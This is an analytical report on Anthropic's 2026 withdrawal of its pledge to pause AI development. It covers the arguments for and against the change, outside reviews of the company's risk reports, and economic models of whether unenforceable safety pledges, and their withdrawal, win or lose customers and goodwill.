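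He writes that the main hope in 2023 was that a company would work hard on safeguards to avoid the embarrassment of missing its own published standard. The policies were also meant to test practices that regulators could later require, and to help people agree on which capabilities were dangerous. He says a substantial voluntary pause was "not a core goal". METR's original proposal included an escape clause for companies whose rivals rushed ahead, provided they told their staff, their board and the authorities that their scaling was no longer safe.

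Karnofsky's earlier writing mostly supports him. One critic pointed to his 2024 paper on if-then commitments, which describes companies delaying a model "if needed" and attaches no condition about competitors. But the paper later suggests an escape clause about competitors. Karnofsky wasn't at Anthropic in 2023, however, so his hopes for such policies in general don't establish what Anthropic told people about its own.

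Karnofsky next argues that Anthropic could not have met the higher standards in time. In February 2026, its leaders saw a reasonable probability that models would cross the next thresholds within two years. People generally understood the old policy to require protection against state-backed thieves once that happened. Karnofsky saw no way to achieve this so quickly without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be the same.

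Anthropic supported this with a report by the research organization RAND, which calls its highest security level, SL5, "currently not possible". But the standard that Anthropic moved into its industry recommendations was roughly SL4, one level lower. The quotation doesn't show that SL4 was also out of reach, and the support for that claim is mainly Karnofsky's judgment.

Karnofsky also argues that strict thresholds distorted the company's risk assessments, since it had a motive not to find that a model had crossed one. It was also hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic adopted ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that the risk of helping people build weapons was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky concludes that it was a mistake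 to expect one clear moment at which a company could stop and convince the world to act.

This is his best argument, and it raises a problem for if-then commitments in general, but it doesn't fully support his conclusion. A company that can't tell whether its model is dangerous could pause for longer. The old policy favored that response because it required an affirmative case that a model was well short of each threshold.

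Karnofsky credits the old policy with one success, making Anthropic's models resistant to jailbreaks for chemical and biological weapons. Many busy teams had to cooperate to build filters, run them cheaply on live products, handle complaints from customers the filters wrongly blocked, and get partner companies to use them too. He believes they wouldn't have done so without something very much like the RSP, though he isn't sure the result justified the effort. He calls the results on information security mixed, because the policy concentrated work on a few measures that may not have been the best.

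Karnofsky takes from this that public goals work when they are ambitious but achievable, which is the reasoning behind the Roadmap. Critics can reply that the jailbreak work succeeded under a rule that made safeguards a condition of launching a model, and that the Roadmap has no such rule. Karnofsky is optimistic but accepts that it is an open question whether softer goals will push people as hard.

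Anthropic could have kept the pledge and also published the new documents. Karnofsky argues against this because staff need to know whether to work on what is achievable or on what would make risks very low. He also argues that Risk Reports written under threat of a pause would have become attempts to prove that no pause was needed. Anthropic could also have waited until it needed the escape clause, which he concedes would not have been obviously wrong.

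He doesn't rule out a unilateral pause either. But he objects to promising one in advance, because he expected it to make Anthropic look "deluded and over-alarmist" in the political climate of early 2026 and to help its rivals raise money and recruit.

### What employees said

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, had pressed Anthropic employees about the supposed promise not to advance the frontier. He says they told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company to the mast, like Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him up so he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. He says that in almost every conversation they contrasted the RSP with any vaguer promises and told him to hold Anthropic to it.

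Another critic wrote that Anthropic had broken a meaningful promise that people had relied on in making career decisions. Karnofsky replied that there was probably some truth in such claims, but that he was surprised by how few specifics he had seen about "who promised what" and who had acted on it. He had mostly seen one quotation from an Anthropic researcher, who says critics misread it. The researcher had been answering a complaint that the policy didn't say when Anthropic would pause, and had replied that it plainly did, which doesn't rule out the company changing the policy later.

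Habryka describes private conversations but names no employees and gives no dates, and nobody has published a record of what they said. Still, his account is first-hand, covers many conversations, and fits the company's own summary of March 2025. Karnofsky's request for specifics is fair for the claim that particular people took jobs or gave money because of the pause. It answers less well the claim that the company let people believe in a pause, which he largely concedes.

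The employees may well have been sincere. In 2024 another critic warned that the policy didn't strictly require a pause, because Anthropic could revise it, and guessed that many of the company's staff hadn't thought about this. If that guess was right, outsiders could have been misled without anyone lying. The warning also shows that a careful reader could notice this loophole two years before Anthropic used it.

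Critics argue that a promise isn't a promise if the company that made it can rewrite it at any time. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says that "anytime" is wrong, since he began pushing for the new version in February 2025 and it took a year. The process did slow the change, but outsiders couldn't see it or rely on it. His timeline also means that he was already arguing for a different policy when Anthropic described the RSP in March 2025 as a commitment not to train or deploy without adequate safeguards. This doesn't make the description false, because one adviser's view is not a company's decision. But the public went on reading the firm version for eleven months while people inside the company debated replacing it.

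### The assessment by Williams and Freund

Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund wrote the most balanced outside assessment, in a post for the blog of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. The post gives their views, not the institute's. Of the three options they compare for Anthropic, they prefer dropping the pledge, explaining why and offering something in return. The company could instead have kept the pledge and paused, which would have made it lose its place at the frontier, or kept the pledge and used the escape clause, which would have tempted it to understate how much risk its models added.

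Williams and Freund still see real losses, and think Anthropic is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks without the pledge. A pause would have shown the world that the company meant its warnings, and it will not cause the same alarm by acknowledging high risk in a Risk Report and going ahead anyway. Other developers may copy the weaker commitments without publishing the reports. Williams and Freund also argue that if Anthropic believes only regulation can solve the problem, it should be pushing for regulation harder than it was.

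They also suggest promises that Anthropic could have kept whatever its rivals did, such as minimum staffing for the Roadmap's goals, or a board vote before it releases any model above a certain capability. These would have been little burden, and their absence weakens Anthropic's claim that it promised everything it responsibly could on its own.

### Later versions and their first tests

Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July 2026. Version 3.4, in force since 8 July, was still current when Anthropic last updated its policy page on 2 December.

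Some of these changes tightened the policy. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs the Trust's approval for the choice of reviewers. Since July, Anthropic has had to disclose each redaction in a public report. Another July change loosened the policy by requiring Anthropic to show the fully unredacted reports to at least 200 employees, where previously all staff with regular clearance could read them. Anthropic cited its growth and the sensitivity of some material, but fewer employees can now notice if the public version omits something important.

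In April Anthropic also added that it would "strongly consider" a pause to make its models safer, even in cases that the appendix on competitors doesn't cover. This is a statement of intention, and Anthropic called the change mostly a clarification. Still, it corrects the impression that the company had given up on pausing altogether.

The threshold for automated research was the hardest part to write. In February, a model would cross it by being able to compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. By July, the threshold would be crossed if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the company were to "observe or expect" a doubling in the rate of progress that was plausibly due to automated research and likely to lead to further acceleration. Anthropic also decided that the threshold would not be met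 if AI sped up research a great deal but other factors slowed it down by as much.

The new system's first serious test concerned this threshold. Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026) in August. In November METR reviewed the report and found that it had understated how much AI was accelerating the company's research.

METR had studied that acceleration separately, with access to internal data. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI's help with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

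Williams and Freund had worried that Anthropic would be "grading its own homework", and METR, an outside reviewer, found that Anthropic's assessment had been too generous. One would expect a company assessing itself to err in that direction. But METR was able to find the error and publish its finding within about three months, although the redactions mean the public has to take METR's word for much of it.

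On 10 November, Anthropic said in a filing for its stock-market flotation that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The filing gives weak support to Karnofsky's claim that a company will be franker about its models when doing so doesn't oblige it to stop. The support is weak because companies that mislead investors in such filings face legal penalties, and because METR's findings had just come out.

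Crossing the threshold alone doesn't oblige Anthropic to pause. The policy calls for ambitious security research, central monitoring of all critical AI development, systematic tests of how Anthropic's models behave, and Risk Reports that outside experts review. The appendix would require a delay only if Anthropic were also far ahead of its rivals, or if all its close rivals could show that their own models were safe.

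The outcome might have been very different under the old policy. The February threshold was Anthropic's earlier working definition of the higher of its two research thresholds, a level at which people expected the company to need protection against state-backed thieves. Anthropic has since changed the wording, so it is uncertain whether the old threshold would have been met. But the company announced that it had reached the new one less than nine months after withdrawing the pause. Karnofsky's side and the critics are both right about the timing, but they interpret it differently. His side sees confirmation that the old rule was about to require something Anthropic couldn't deliver, while the critics see confirmation that Anthropic dropped the promise just before it would have begun to constrain the company.

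Anthropic then slowed down somewhat anyway. On 30 November Amodei revealed that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the delay was mainly to gain time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no security incident had prompted it. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up.

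The 2023 policy would have required a pause for these same reasons. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If so, Anthropic will seldom have the clear lead that would require it to delay under the appendix.

Amodei also announced a new pledge. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable. He called this an experiment and a small first step. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compared it to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. Two weeks is short, but the pledge doesn't depend on what competitors do, and it takes effect with the next frontier model, so outsiders won't have to wait years to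 ask whether Anthropic kept it.

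## How can a pledge that nobody can enforce benefit a company?

A company can benefit from a safety pledge as soon as people believe it, which may be years before the company has to do anything difficult. Customers may prefer its products, engineers may prefer to work there, and officials may see less need for new rules. Yet publishing a pledge takes almost no money or effort. Economists have studied why anyone would believe such a statement and when a dishonest company would gain by making one.

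### Costly signals and cheap talk

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) examines how employers can tell good workers from bad ones before hiring them. Asking applicants doesn't help, because they would all claim to be good. But employers can learn something from a qualification that is hard to get, such as a degree, if good workers can get it more easily than bad workers can.

In Spence's numerical example, one group of workers is worth 1 to the employer and the other is worth 2. Any amount of education costs the weaker group twice as much, in money and effort, as the stronger group. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least a certain amount of education and 1 to everyone else. Reaching that amount raises a worker's wage by 1, so if it costs the weaker workers more than 1 and the stronger workers less than 1, only the stronger workers will get it. The employer can then tell the groups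 apart, although education makes nobody in the example more productive. If education cost both groups the same, they would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing.

A safety pledge is more like a job applicant's own word that they are able. Economists call this cheap talk. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, describe it as costless, nonbinding messages that the listener can't verify. Cheap talk can still be informative. If an able worker would enjoy a demanding job and a less able one would hate it, neither has a reason to lie about their ability. But if the job pays so well that both want it, the employer learns nothing from a claim to be able. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, makes the same point about any speaker who always wants the same response.

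Farrell and Rabin suggest two tests for a statement about what the speaker will do: whether the speaker would want people to believe it only if it were true, and whether being believed would give the speaker a reason to carry it out. A promise to pause alone fails the first test because the company wants people to trust it whether or not it plans to pause. It fails the second because the public's trust doesn't reduce what the company would lose by pausing.

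A promise to pause if rivals do can pass the second test. If the rivals believe it and stop, a company that would rather everyone stopped than everyone raced may want to stop too. But the promise fails the first test, because a company that secretly planned to carry on would also want its rivals to stop. The game theorist Robert Aumann argued that talk achieves nothing in such cases. Farrell and Rabin suspected that it would help a good deal, and noted that people seem to lie less than game theory suggests.

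An if-then commitment requires little of a company at first because the demanding part comes later, if at all. By contrast, Anthropic made an immediate sacrifice when it held back its Claude model until another company had released a similar one.

But breaking a promise may damage a company even if the promise was easy to make. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, counts public commitments to test AI models as a kind of costly signal called "tying hands", in which the speaker is penalized only if it fails to follow through. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) explains that for this to work, the penalty has to be larger than what an insincere party would gain by breaking its word. Otherwise that party can make the promise and break it once doing so is to its advantage. The paper is about how the United States could reassure other countries that it wouldn't use powerful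 AI to threaten their survival, but the reasoning also applies to companies.

Patell and Guest also warn that a penalty that looks large today may look small once powerful AI has changed what is at stake. Similarly, a capability that triggers an AI company's promise to pause may also make the model more valuable to sell.

### Disclosure under threat of exposure

Misleading people hurts a company only if someone finds out. Lyon and Maxwell (2011), in *Greenwash*, built an economic model of a firm in this situation. They define greenwash as publishing good news about a firm's environmental or social performance and withholding the bad, so that true statements give people too favorable a picture. One of their examples is the cruise line Royal Caribbean, which pointed to its advanced wastewater systems although it had installed them on only 3 of its 26 ships.

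The firm in the model has two activities, each of which may turn out well or badly for the environment. The public knows how likely success is but doesn't see the results, and the manager has only a certain chance of learning each one. The manager can publish a result or keep quiet, but can't lie. If the firm announces one success and says nothing about the other activity, an activist investigates. The activist may find a hidden failure and punish the firm, for instance with a boycott.

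The activist doesn't punish the firm for failing or for saying nothing. A firm that knows it has one success and one failure can publish both, only the success, or neither. It publishes only the success if there is no penalty for doing so. It never does this if the expected penalty (the punishment multiplied by the chance of being punished) is at least as large as the difference in value between a success and a failure.

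With a smaller penalty, the firm's choice depends on what people already expect of it. A firm that people expect to do badly publishes both results, because the success is a welcome surprise and people already expected the failure. A firm with middling prospects greenwashes. A firm that people expect to do well stays silent, because announcing a success would barely improve its reputation, while revealing a failure would badly damage it. The firm can do this because the public can't tell whether the manager is hiding something or doesn't know the results.

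Tougher scrutiny therefore reduces greenwashing but can also reduce the information the public gets. Some firms start publishing failures they would have hidden. Others publish nothing, especially those with good prospects and poor knowledge of their own results. If the penalty is high enough to end greenwashing and the manager has a 50% chance of learning each result, a firm with a mixed record publishes nothing when its chance of success is above two-thirds. If the manager has a 90% chance of learning each result, the cut-off rises to about 91%, because the public is more likely to take silence as a sign of bad news.

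AI developers often can't tell from their tests how dangerous their models are, so those with good reputations resemble the firms that go silent in the model. If critics seize on every awkward detail in a safety report, the company may include fewer details in the next one. But silence has a drawback in AI that it doesn't have in the model. The Future of Life Institute's index, for example, gives companies credit for answering its survey.

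There is some evidence that scrutiny affects real firms. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill in 1989, other major oil companies also wrote more about the environment in their annual reports. Lyon and Maxwell interpret this as a response to closer attention from activists. In an LSE post (2016), researchers who had studied selective disclosure around the world reported that outside scrutiny and norms of transparency were key influences on how much companies greenwash.

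The model applies better to safety reports than to pledges, because it concerns existing results. When a company promises to pause, an investigator has no hidden test result to find, only an intention. According to Princeton Alumni Weekly, Lyon has since written about a newer form of greenwashing that concerns the future. Outsiders may be unable to expose a false promise until it falls due, and by then the company may have benefited from it for years.

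### A worked example

Suppose a company promises to stop development if its models gain a certain dangerous capability. The figures here are invented. The pledge brings the company goodwill worth $100 million a year. Each year there is a one-in-four chance that a model gains the capability, so on average the pledge lasts four years and brings in $400 million. Keeping the promise would then cost the company $1 billion, while dropping it would cost $300 million in lost goodwill.

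A company that never meant to keep the promise drops it and gains an average of $100 million over four years. Each year it earns $100 million but runs a one-in-four risk of losing $300 million. That risk costs it an average of $75 million a year, which leaves an average annual profit of $25 million.

The pledge separates sincere companies from insincere ones only if dropping it costs a company more than $400 million, on top of the $100 million a year it stops receiving. If people merely stop rewarding the company when it breaks its word, it keeps everything it has already earned.

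A sincere company that keeps its promise earns $400 million from the pledge and spends $1 billion on stopping. If it stops only because it promised to, the pledge leaves it $600 million worse off. But if it would have stopped anyway, the $1 billion isn't a cost of the pledge, and the pledge leaves it $400 million better off. A pledge can therefore meet Spence's condition that the signal cost less for the better type.

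In the next table, one number changes at a time, and amounts are in millions of dollars. The last two columns are for a company that always intended to drop the pledge.

| Change | Goodwill earned | Average net result | Loss on dropping needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | +100 | More than 400 |
| Goodwill is worth 50 a year | 200 | −100 | More than 200 |
| The yearly chance of the promise falling due is one in ten | 1,000 | +700 | More than 1,000 |
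| Dropping the pledge costs 500 | 400 | −100 | More than 400 |
| Keeping the promise costs 2,000 | 400 | +100 | More than 400 |
| Complying costs 30 a year until the promise falls due | 400 | −20 | More than 280 |

An insincere company is most tempted by a pledge that probably won't come due for a long time. If dropping the promise would cost $300 million, the company would keep it only if keeping it cost less. Above that amount, doubling the cost of keeping the promise makes no difference, because the company already plans to drop it.

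It also takes a larger penalty to make companies keep their pledges than to deter insincere pledges. A $500 million penalty would discourage a company from making a promise it planned to break, because the promise would earn it only $400 million. But by the time the promise falls due, the company has already earned that money. If it now cares only about money, it will compare the cost of dropping the pledge with the $1 billion cost of keeping it, so a $500 million penalty wouldn't be enough to make it comply, even if it had made the promise sincerely.

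The public may also learn to discount pledges. *The Confidence Game* (2026) briefly reviews work on reputation, which suggests that people's uncertainty about whom they are dealing with can encourage imitation. Suppose the goodwill from a pledge is proportional to the share of pledging companies that are sincere, and is worth $100 million a year if they all are. Insincere companies would keep joining until the goodwill fell to $75 million a year, because four years of it would then equal the $300 million they lose by dropping the pledge. A quarter of the pledges would then be insincere. So a pledge can still be some evidence of sincerity even if the penalty is too small to keep every insincere company out.

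*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) studied the effect of penalties in a model of an AI race. Working safely is slower and more expensive, but working unsafely risks a disaster that would wipe out a developer's gains. Two developers can agree in advance to work safely, and either can then cheat. In the model, such agreements led to good outcomes for society in short races if the other developer or an outside institution punished cheats by slowing them down. Developers who made no promise went unpunished, which is an advantage when the risk is low and society benefits from speed.

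This argument is weaker for the pledges AI companies have actually made. In the model, an agreement takes effect only if both developers accept it, and breaking it carries a penalty. Most AI companies wrote their safety frameworks alone, and a rival has no comparable way to slow down a company that breaks its own framework.

### Gains and good faith

A sincere company that changes its mind gets the same $400 million as one that lied from the start, and pays the same $300 million for dropping the pledge. A company's gain therefore doesn't prove that it acted in bad faith. Many models of signaling assume that a party's intentions stay fixed, but Patell and Guest, writing about governments, point out that decision-makers can leave or change their aims. Companies also change leaders and strategies.

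A loss does not prove good faith either. In the original example, the promise has about a 44% chance of falling due in the first two years. If it does, the insincere company has earned at most $200 million and loses money when it drops the pledge. Overall, the company has only about a 42% chance of making a profit, although it comes out ahead on average because some pledges stand for many years. To judge a company's intentions, people need other evidence, such as what its leaders wrote to each other when they made the pledge.

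### The three parts of a net benefit

A company's net gain from a pledge it later dropped is the goodwill it earned while the pledge stood, minus what it spent on complying and what it lost by dropping the pledge. Each of the three has to be estimated from separate evidence.

The best evidence that a pledge benefited a company is a decision that would have gone differently without it. A buyer might have recorded the pledge as a reason for choosing the company, or a recruit might have turned down a better offer because of it. Researchers could also test this by offering people the same product with and without the pledge. Polls in which people say they value safety are weaker evidence, since people can say so without giving anything up. If the pledge helped to delay regulation, the company gained from that too, though rivals that promised nothing may have gained as well.

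The cost of complying with a pledge includes only what the company wouldn't have spent otherwise. The Carnegie Endowment primer quotes Anthropic as saying that its security, red-teaming and other teams "had to greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of being ready for ASL-3 models. That suggests complying added costs, but any company with valuable model weights would have spent something on protecting them anyway. Delayed launches and computing power used for extra tests also count. An estimate that omits these costs overstates how profitable the pledge was.

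If customers cancelled contracts, employees resigned, or officials became less willing to trust a company because it dropped a pledge, that could be evidence that dropping it hurt the company. If few people reacted, they may not have minded the change or known about it. Anthropic's changelog didn't mention that the company had broadened its escape clause in October 2024, so a muted response to that change would be weak evidence of how much people valued the original.

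### Why revenue is not enough

Revenue is easier to find than any of this evidence, but it reflects everything else that changed as well as the pledge. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a company's revenue rises from $2 billion to $6 billion in the year after it drops a pledge. Dropping the pledge may still have lost it $300 million in sales, if revenue would otherwise have reached $6.3 billion. Similarly, if revenue rises while a pledge is in force, the cause may be better models and growing demand for AI.

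Comparing the company with a rival that made no pledge helps account for overall demand, but not for differences in the quality of their models. Companies that make pledges may also differ from others in ways that affect sales. If a company drops a pledge because competition has become fiercer, that competition may also reduce its sales, which would make dropping the pledge look more harmful to sales than it was.

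Anthropic's reversal is especially hard to study this way. The company published version 3.0 of its policy in the same week as its public dispute with the Pentagon, which may also have changed customers' opinions of it. The US government then restricted two of its new models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and lifted the restrictions on 30 June, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). A comparison of revenue before and after February would include the effects of the dispute, the restrictions and the new models. A better test would compare customers who knew that Anthropic had dropped the pledge with otherwise similar customers who didn't, while both groups could buy the same models at the same prices.

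## Do safety pledges win customers and public goodwill, and are these lost when a pledge is dropped?

Anthropic has told investors that its "safety-focused positioning" may attract businesses, and that it could lose customers if it came to be seen as less focused on safety. It made both statements in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public.

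These statements are risk factors, which don't measure anything. American companies have to describe the main things that could make their shares a bad investment, and shareholders can sue over an important omission. Careful lawyers therefore list almost anything that might go wrong, usually with the word "may" or "could" and without a probability. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that Anthropic's warnings fill about 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages and include the end of humanity.

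The website The State of AI argues that such warnings still mean more in a prospectus than elsewhere. For years Anthropic could talk about existential risk with little downside, and the talk set it apart from its rivals, but the company is legally liable for what it writes in a prospectus. That liability is a good reason to believe Anthropic's managers think customers could leave over safety, but it doesn't show how many customers came because of safety.

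Another figure in the prospectus suggests that customers mainly want capable models. In the third quarter of 2026, over 80% of Anthropic's revenue came from models released in the preceding six months, so the company would probably lose business fast if its models stopped improving. The figure is weaker evidence of why customers chose Anthropic over OpenAI or Google. A business that picked Anthropic purely for its safety record would also move to the newest Claude model when it came out, and its spending would count towards the 80%.

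The company's growth is more informative. Its revenue rose 45% from the second quarter to the third, which would be very fast for most companies but was a sharp slowdown for Anthropic. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) attributed the slowdown largely to a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with its rivals'. Users had disliked several versions of Claude Opus, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Mowshowitz also mentions problems with data retention and a possible seasonal dip, and his is only one informed reading of a single quarter. But the growth rate fell by more than half even though Anthropic made no large change to its safety promises in those months.

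Business customers have their own reasons to care about safety, since an AI agent with access to a company's systems can delete files or leak secrets. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* listed damage to "enterprise trust" among the possible consequences of such failures, and called safety central to Anthropic's brand. A promise to pause training, however, mostly protects the public. Customers might see it as a drawback, since a developer that pauses will be late with its next model. Anthropic could therefore withdraw its pause pledge and keep the reputation for safe products that businesses pay for.

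### Two decisions in one week

On Tuesday, 24 February 2026, Anthropic published a policy that dropped its pause pledge. The same day, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, met Dario Amodei and demanded that Anthropic let the Pentagon use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused that week to lift its limit on what the Pentagon could do with Claude.

Anthropic had already loosened its terms for national security customers, but its contracts still prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Hegseth gave the company until Friday to drop these restrictions. It refused on Thursday, according to a court opinion summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

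In response, President Trump said he had directed every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude presented "a significant supply chain risk", and three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. OpenAI had already made a deal on 27 February to supply ChatGPT for classified work in Anthropic's place.

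Anthropic sued, and the courts have reached different conclusions. In August a federal district court in California largely sided with the company, ruling that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. On 25 September a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. The majority found that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk under a 2018 law on government purchasing.

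On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that Hegseth had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress requires, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the court would grant it, based on three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings favoring the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

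Anthropic lost government business because of the refusal. It warned in its prospectus that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and that customers might delay purchases, decide not to buy, or demand extra protection in their contracts.

### How app users responded

Consumers responded within days. The table gives United States estimates for the days around the refusal and the OpenAI deal from Sensor Tower, a research firm that estimates mobile app use. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports these figures. Each percentage is a change from the day before.

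| Measure | Claude | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads, Friday 27 February | +37% | +14% |
| Downloads, Saturday 28 February | +51% | −13% |
| Daily users, Saturday 28 February | +5% | −13% |
| Daily users, Sunday 1 March | +8% | −5% |
| Uninstalls, Saturday 28 February | no figure | +295% |
| One-star reviews, Saturday 28 February | no figure | +775% |
| Rank in Apple's US App Store, Saturday 28 February | 1st | 2nd |

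Claude's daily downloads more than doubled in two days. On Monday 2 March they overtook ChatGPT's for the first time. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), also using Sensor Tower's data, reported that Claude was by then the most popular app across all US phone systems. Some of the new users paid, and Claude's revenue from in-app subscriptions rose 28% on the Friday and another 25% on the Saturday.

Several details make the surge look smaller than it did in the headlines. The 295% jump in uninstalls is relative to an ordinary day, and Sensor Tower gave no count, so it doesn't show how many people left. Some of Saturday's fall in daily users may have been a normal weekend dip, since many people use ChatGPT for work or study. Lee's comparison with the previous week shows a drop of only 2%. ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times the size of Claude's.

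Claude had also been rising before the dispute became a crisis. It ranked 124th in the App Store on 28 January and was in or near the twenties by 22 February, four days before Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms. Climbing from there to first place required far more downloads, so the refusal probably still mattered a great deal. Google's Gemini, which was not involved in the dispute, is a rough guide to what would have happened without it. Gemini's downloads rose 9% over the same two days, compared with a usual daily rise of 2%. General interest in AI apps may explain a little of Claude's gain, but not most of it.

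Sensor Tower's figures stop on 3 March, so they can't show whether the new users stayed. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* reported that an analyst at the research firm Emarketer said in June that Claude had a solid base of business users but was "just not competitive as a consumer AI platform". One analyst's opinion doesn't prove that the new users left, but it is evidence against a lasting shift in the consumer market.

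### Comparing the two decisions

The surge is good evidence that a company can win customers by visibly refusing to give something up. Anthropic's refusal resembled a costly signal in Spence's sense, because a company that didn't care about surveillance or autonomous weapons would have found it much easier to sign. People could see what Anthropic stood to lose, and within a week they could see the loss happening. They can't see either of these when a company publishes a safety framework on its website.

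It is much weaker evidence that customers value safety pledges. The dispute involved an unpopular demand, a president whom many Americans dislike and a rival that took the contract the same week. Some people may have deleted ChatGPT because they were angry with OpenAI, then downloaded the best-known alternative. Others approved of Anthropic for reasons unrelated to AI safety. A fellow at the libertarian Cato Institute told the Inquirer that it was "applaudable" for a company to stand up to the government over its ethics and its business choices, a view that could apply to a company in any industry.

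The comparison also cannot show that Anthropic lost nothing by withdrawing the pause pledge. The company withdrew it on the Tuesday and refused the Pentagon on the Thursday, which leaves only two days to observe a separate reaction. If a few thousand users deleted Claude over the pledge, the influx of new users that weekend would have hidden the loss. The refusal may also have protected Anthropic's reputation directly, since many people first heard of the company that week as the one that had refused the Pentagon.

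Most app users had probably never heard of the pause pledge. If so, the pledge couldn't have attracted them directly, and its withdrawal couldn't have driven them away. It may have attracted some indirectly, by persuading journalists and experts who then described Anthropic as the careful developer. A reputation that customers pick up second-hand can outlast the promise that helped create it, because few of them will check whether the promise still stands.

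OpenAI's history fits this explanation. Its usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses of its models until January 2024, when the company removed those words, as Biddle (2024) reported in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"*. The change drew criticism in the press, but the wave of uninstalls came two years later, when OpenAI signed a contract that put the new policy to use. Users reacted far more to a specific government contract than to the change in policy wording, although the contract also got much more publicity.

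### Revenue and valuation after the reversal

Anthropic's revenue grew rapidly after it withdrew the pledge in February. It took in $4.6 billion in all of 2025 and $16.2 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*. Mowshowitz puts third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion. Given the 45% growth rate from the second quarter to the third, revenue was about $4.6 billion in the first quarter, as much as in all of 2025, and about $11.6 billion in the second.

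Its valuation rose too. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in a funding round announced on 12 February, twelve days before the reversal. When it went public in November, it priced its shares at $83, valuing the company at roughly $1.5 trillion (Inquisitr, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion*, 2026). The shares began trading on the 19th and briefly took its value above $2 trillion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). They closed just above $97, on a day when the main US stock indexes fell to seven-month lows.

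Anthropic also reported a loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of the year. Most of that was an accounting charge: it had issued notes whose value rose with its share price, and it recorded the increase as a cost. Mowshowitz calculates that the company generated $3.9 billion in cash in the first half of the year.

These numbers show that dropping the pledge did not ruin Anthropic commercially, but growth this fast could hide a substantial loss. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) credited the company's lead over its rivals largely to its early focus on business customers, which began years before the reversal.

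There is very little direct evidence of a reaction to the reversal. No large customer appears to have announced that it was leaving Anthropic because of the withdrawn pledge, and press coverage of the share sale focused on growth, losses, politics and the outlook for AI. Some customers could have left quietly, since they rarely say publicly why they cancel a contract or choose a competitor. But the widely known decision in the Pentagon dispute drew a commercial reaction, and nothing similar followed the policy change.

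Investors might even have welcomed the change. A company that promises to stop training under certain conditions is, in effect, promising to let its rivals catch up, and investors would normally pay less for its shares as a result. Mowshowitz thought the prospectus played down both the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If that reading is right, the company's managers judged that investors wanted to hear about safety as a selling point but would be less keen on it as an expense.

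Anthropic was a private company when it withdrew the pledge in February, so it had no public share price to react. Now that it has one, economists can compare its shares with those of similar companies around any later change, starting with the training delay that Amodei revealed on 30 November, although a single announcement gives a noisy answer.

### Experiments on ethical claims and hypocrisy

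Experiments avoid some of these problems, because researchers can change a company's claims while keeping its product the same. In *Consumer Demand for the Fair Trade Label*, Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira (2015) put either a Fair Trade label or an uninformative label on the same coffees in 26 stores of a US grocery chain. Sales of the two most popular bulk coffees were almost 10% higher with the Fair Trade label.

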